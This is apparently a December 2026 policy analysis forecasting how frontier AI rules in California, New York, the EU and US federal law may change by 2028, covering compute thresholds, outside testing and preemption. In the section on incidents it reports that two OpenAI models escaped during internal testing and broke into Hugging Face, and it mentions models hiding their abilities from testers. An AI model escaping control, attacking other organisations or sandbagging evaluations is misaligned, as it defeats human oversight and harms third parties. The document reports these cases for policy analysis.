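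A developer can also warn a governor that it will invest elsewhere, or argue that the growing patchwork of state laws calls for a federal one. Lift makers, who are covered by a single EU regulation, can do neither. The credibility of the threat to leave is doubtful, because a state can apply its law to any developer that offers a model to its residents. There is clearer evidence of states copying one another than of developers leaving. New York replaced its own definitions with California's, though Illinois kept the audits that California had dropped.

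Egerod and Junk could treat their 50 issues as largely separate contests, but SB 53 and RAISE are closer to a single contest, because Hochul's changes brought New York's text into line with a law that Newsom had already signed. Developers who won a concession in California did not have to win all of it again in New York, so the two laws are weaker evidence than two separate contests would be.

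## What will shape the obligations on frontier model developers

Governments will have several chances to change the duties of frontier developers before the end of 2028. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027 on whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer (listed on the state's register as *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). That month, a new governor takes office in California and a Democratic Congress takes office in Washington, where it will have to deal with President Trump until January 2029. In the EU, the delayed high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028, and each date gives industry a reason to ask for the AI Act to be reopened.

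### Incidents and public alarm

An incident can lead to stricter duties by giving legislators a reason to act that voters understand and by showing what existing law leaves out. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by two models that escaped during internal testing at OpenAI, did both. OpenAI disclosed the break-in although no California rule required it to (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under that law, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that harms only a company's computers does not count.

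A month later OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. This definition fits the July incident and little else, and would exclude, for example, a model that concealed its abilities from its testers.

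Governor Newsom's proposals go much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. It would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a bill that required developers to be able to shut their models down. The recommendations cite dozens of recent incidents, which probably explain much of his change in position. But Newsom is leaving office and will not have to answer to developers for the results, and the recommendations are not binding. Their adoption depends on the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who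 has promised to move quickly on legislation from January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The public favours stricter AI rules in general terms. AP-NORC presents a national poll in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and Ortutay and Sanders describe it in more detail in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). They report that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. About eight in ten say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapprove of how Trump is handling AI.

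These answers are weaker evidence about future laws than they appear. Respondents rated goals without being told of any trade-offs, and protecting workers was about as popular as human control, so a politician could respond to the poll with a retraining programme and no new duties for developers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans also have little confidence in either party to manage AI, so neither party yet has a reputation on the issue to defend. Public alarm should be most likely to produce new duties in states where one party can legislate alone, and it will fade unless further incidents renew it.

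### The competitiveness argument

Opponents of new obligations argue that they slow domestic developers while foreign rivals carry on. Trump has resisted slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. Voters seem less convinced. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults rated promoting technological innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. The argument has also weakened somewhat because leaders of frontier companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

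A second version concerns competition between American companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a draft federal safety bill that would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him calling the bill "Anthropic-written" and warning that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The argument is that large developers can easily afford the new duties, which would protect them from start-ups. This argument can win votes even if it is wrong, and Wei and colleagues found that few policy experts believed big developers wanted strict rules for that reason.

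In Europe the same argument mostly concerns companies other than frontier developers. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Omnibus made cosmetic changes and only bought Brussels time. Raposo objects to excessive demands on high-risk systems, not to the duties on general-purpose models. Pressure to cut the AI Act will therefore be strongest where frontier developers have least to gain, though a bill that reopens the high-risk rules can also reopen those for general-purpose models.

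### Divided developers and their customers

Frontier developers no longer lobby as a single group. OpenAI wants a stronger SB 53, Anthropic wants a federal law, and leaders or backers of the two companies have funded opposing election campaigns. Masnick (2026) describes another split in July 2026, when Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but added their names within days, while Anthropic did not sign.

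The letter shows that the camps change with the issue. A legislator who proposes incident reporting can now quote OpenAI and Anthropic in support, while one who proposes duties on open-weight models would face nearly the whole industry except Anthropic. These divisions make laws easier to pass but tend to keep them modest, because companies mostly support duties that they already meet or are about to meet. When OpenAI asked California for compulsory monitoring, it was already rewriting its own safety rules.

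Businesses that build on other companies' models still need the developers' documentation to meet their own duties. Those duties start in December 2027 for a bank's credit-scoring system and in August 2028 for products in Section A. As these dates approach, more companies will probably want the EU to keep and enforce its duties on model developers. They are less certain to lobby for this, since a bank may not want to campaign against a supplier it depends on. This pressure is weaker in the United States, because few American companies have comparable duties.

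### Developers' hold on test data

Officials still rely on developers for most of what they know about frontier models. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 leaves this reliance in place. The law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and leaves government bodies to verify their claims. Those claims are hard to verify when the company also controls what outsiders may publish.

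*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, but used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which relied on redacted material. A legislator who reads the assessment learns what METR concluded but cannot check most of the reasons.

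Anthropic has since published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Legislators could write this arrangement into law, as they did with parts of companies' safety frameworks in SB 53. A company could equally argue that voluntary access makes a law unnecessary. That argument would be weak if only one developer offered access, so the outcome probably depends on whether others make similar offers.

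The tests are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as models improve. This favours developers in disputes over the details of rules. If outside experts cannot agree on a test, legislators will struggle to set a numerical limit. A general duty to manage risk leaves the developer to decide what is adequate.

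### American pressure on EU digital rules

Fear of American retaliation reportedly delayed a fine on Google. It could also slow the AI Office's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, or keep a penalty small, even if the AI Act doesn't change.

American officials now have a weaker case against the AI Act's model duties than in 2025. A US consumer regulator is investigating the same two companies over safety incidents, and California proposes powers similar to the AI Office's. American officials can hardly call a European request for safety documents discriminatory when an American agency has demanded similar ones. American pressure will still favour weaker duties until at least January 2029, but it will probably affect enforcement more than the Act's text.

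### Regulators and courts

Some authorities can impose duties on developers without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

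The FTC's power over deception matters because developers have published many promises. A company that tells customers it tests every model in a certain way, and then skips the test, may have deceived them even if no law required the test. A voluntary safety framework could become partly enforceable this way. FTC cases often end in a settlement that binds one company for up to 20 years, and past privacy settlements have included regular outside assessments. Such a settlement could give OpenAI or Anthropic heavier duties than their competitors. But the president appoints the commissioners, so the investigation could end quietly if the administration's priorities change.

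In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs have perhaps a 2% chance of getting that order by the end of 2028. California law generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, and a judge may think legislators should decide whether to halt a whole field of research. The suit could still affect regulation if it lasts long enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal test results, because legislators might then learn things that SB 53 does not require companies to disclose.

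### Capable models below the thresholds

A developer can also avoid duties without seeking an exemption, by training a model with less computing power than the law specifies. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

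Anthropic's figure is directly comparable with California's threshold. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, relays a clarification that Anthropic's figure also includes these later stages. The table applies the laws to two hypothetical models, both from a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

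| Law or proposal | Which models it covers | Model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations | Model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic model duties | All general-purpose models on the EU market | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act, duties for systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25; the Commission can add others | Covered | Missed, unless the Commission adds it |
| SB 53 (California) | Above 10^26 | Missed | Missed |
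| RAISE Act (New York) | Above 10^26 | Missed | Missed |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10^26, at a cost of more than $100 million | Missed | Missed |
| Federal draft that Sacks criticises | Above 10^25 | Covered | Missed |

The developer of the first model would have to assess and reduce its risks in the EU, but in California it would not have to publish a safety plan for the model or report incidents involving it. The vetoed SB 1047 would not have covered the model initially either, because the two bills start from the same threshold. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have kept to the original draft. The older bill had one advantage in that it would have let a state agency reset the threshold from 2027.

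Kaplan's statement covers most of Anthropic's models but not all. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and has legal duties for those models. The company also applies its own safety policies to models below that threshold. The gap in the law's coverage matters more for a developer that would do only what the law requires.

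A threshold on single training runs is also a poor measure of a company's resources. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that goes to serving customers and running experiments, neither of which counts towards the compute of a released model. A developer could spend billions on experiments, discover a more efficient method, and then train a powerful model with little enough compute to stay under the threshold.

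The gap will widen if methods keep improving. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by three quarters each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in December 2026 would take 2.5 × 10^25 a year later and about 6 × 10^24 by December 2028, which is below even the EU's threshold. California's legislators expected something like this. They wrote in SB 53's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

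Sacks, by contrast, wants a higher threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said on 30 November that 10^25 is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOPs used for leading models. His statement and Kaplan's, published four days later, can both be true of different companies. But a threshold of 10^27 would cover hardly any of the models released in 2026, since few are known to exceed even 10^26.

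### What could replace a compute threshold

One candidate is pretraining loss, the main subject of Kaplan's article. Loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks, and a lower loss is better. Developers often express it as "perplexity". A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

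Loss measures results, so it would reflect an improvement in a model even if it came from a more efficient method. But a legal test based on loss would not capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a developer could make a model much better at hacking without changing its loss. Two companies' figures would also be comparable only if they measured loss on the same texts, so an inspector would need a shared set that neither company had used in training.

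Legislators could instead test models' abilities directly, but Kinniment and colleagues' finding suggests that such tests would soon need replacing. They could also regulate companies by their spending on AI research, which would have covered Anthropic however much computing power its individual models used, but would miss a small company that builds on others' discoveries. The EU combines a numerical threshold with the power to add models by decision, which is probably the most robust arrangement now in force. It works only if the AI Office learns about a model early and has the staff to assess it.

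### Five forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities in the table are judgements made in December 2026. Each event resolves on what legislators or the Commission have adopted by 31 December 2028, and proposals do not count.

| Event | Probability | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU cuts or delays its model duties | 15% | An adopted EU law that removes or postpones a duty on general-purpose model developers generally, or on all those in the upper tier | A softer Code of Practice, slow enforcement, relief only for smaller or European developers |
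| A compute threshold changes | 65% | A binding act that alters, replaces or adds an alternative to the threshold in the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act | A recommendation, or a Commission decision about a single model |
| A federal law displaces state frontier rules | 15% | A federal statute that makes the main duties of SB 53 or the RAISE Act unenforceable, even temporarily | Executive orders, court rulings, funding conditions |
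| A law makes outside testing of frontier models compulsory | 45% | A US federal or state law, or an EU law, that requires independent testers to examine the models themselves | Voluntary access, audits of company paperwork alone, the EU Code's existing requirement |
| The EU gives smaller or European model developers new special terms | 30% | An EU act or Commission guideline that lightens model duties by company size or location | The concessions in force in December 2026, a general rise in the threshold |

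The EU forecast is low because the duties have already survived the 2025 call for a pause and the AI Omnibus. The Commission has started to enforce them, and incidents in 2026 made them easier to defend. There is perhaps a 25% chance that the Commission proposes a cut or delay in time, and slightly more than half of such proposals would become law with the relief intact. By comparison, the transfer of medical devices out of Section A has about a 60% chance. A second omnibus that reopened the model chapter, or a trade agreement with the United States that mentioned it, would raise the forecast to about 35%. If the Commission has proposed nothing by April 2028, the forecast should fall to 3%, since even the AI Omnibus took eight months to pass.

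A changed threshold is the most likely event because several bodies could change one. California has about a 55% chance of changing its threshold. Its technology department has to make recommendations, Newsom wants standards for all AI developers, and Kaplan's statement has shown that the present threshold misses important models. The EU's chance is about 25%, because the Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act without new legislation. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one change would be 66%. New York adds little to this, since it copied California's definitions and would probably wait for California to act.

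California is more likely to lower its compute threshold or add another test, whereas a European developer whose next model exceeds 10^25 FLOP would have reason to ask the EU for a higher one. The overall estimate should rise to about 75% if the California report recommends a new definition and fall to 50% if it recommends no change.

Congress has about an 18% chance of passing a law that preempts state AI rules, and Trump would probably sign it. Neither party has much reason to hurry, because both may expect better terms after the November 2028 election. Democrats will want real duties on developers in exchange for displacing California's law, and Trump can veto a bill that contains too many. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act and the June draft, which includes three years of preemption, show what a bargain might look like. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has appealed for federal legislation,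 and developers would want it more if California adopted compulsory testing. If a committee votes on a bill with preemption before the end of 2027, the chance of passage would rise to 30%.

Proposals for compulsory outside testing have failed twice in California. SB 1047 was vetoed, and legislators dropped the requirement from SB 53 to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Conditions are better now because Newsom recommends testing, Becerra has pledged to legislate, and the state has passed SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on a register of AI auditors. Illinois is now among the states with a frontier law enacted or in force, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the bill its legislators worked on included compulsory audits. An audit of whether a company follows its own plan would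 not meet the criterion here, because the auditor might never test the model.

California's legislature has about a 55% chance of passing a qualifying law by the end of 2028, and Becerra about a 75% chance of signing it. Other legislatures raise the total probability slightly. That total should rise to 60% if a bill passes one chamber by the summer of 2027, and fall to 25% if Becerra's own proposal makes testing voluntary. The chance that developers will already have to obey such a duty by the end of 2028 is only about 15%. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* reports that the auditor register does not have to be fully running until 1 January 2029, and legislators may not want to require tests before there are enough approved testers.

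Special terms for smaller EU model developers would follow an established pattern. Legislators extended concessions to small mid-caps in the Omnibus with little dispute, and such terms help European companies without mentioning nationality. Terms that openly favoured European companies have about a 3% chance, because they would invite American retaliation. The chance of terms based on size is limited because the basic duties on small models are already light and Mistral may soon be too large to benefit. A Commission proposal to simplify model documentation for small companies would raise that chance to 55%, and a serious incident involving a small developer's model would lower it to 15%.

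### How these estimates compare with other forecasts

Few researchers have published forecasts of AI legislation that can be checked against results. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui et al., 2026) tested language models on 99 AI bills, of which 38 had passed and 61 had failed. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of passed and failed bills identified correctly, on which random guessing would score 0.5. A simple rule that looked only at whether a bill was American and federal scored 0.86. A language model that read only the bill's text scored 0.80, and adding dated events from before the vote raised this to 0.89. A system of several cooperating models scored 0.96, but those models were trained after most of the votes, so their training data may have included the results.

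The federal forecast should start from the low success rate of federal bills and adjust only for specific events. The 15% estimate is higher than the rule implies for a typical bill because it covers every bill Congress might pass in two years, and because a bipartisan draft already exists. The rule would predict success in California, but it applies to existing bills, and nobody has introduced Becerra's yet.

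*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round survey on European AI governance, conducted in mid-2024. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part, mostly academics, policymakers and think tank staff. They rated outcomes on five-point scales, so their answers cannot be converted into probabilities. They agreed that whether European AI rules last will depend more on enforcement than on the rules' scope or technical detail. They also tended to rate the policies they wanted most, such as more citizen participation, as less likely to happen. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second. The survey also predates the agent-era successors to ChatGPT and the AI Omnibus.

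Their emphasis on enforcement is a reason to read the 15% estimate for cuts to the EU's model duties with care. Even if legislators change nothing, the AI Office could accept incomplete documents or close its investigations without a penalty. Developers would then have much of the relief they failed to win from legislators, but this would not count as any of the five events.
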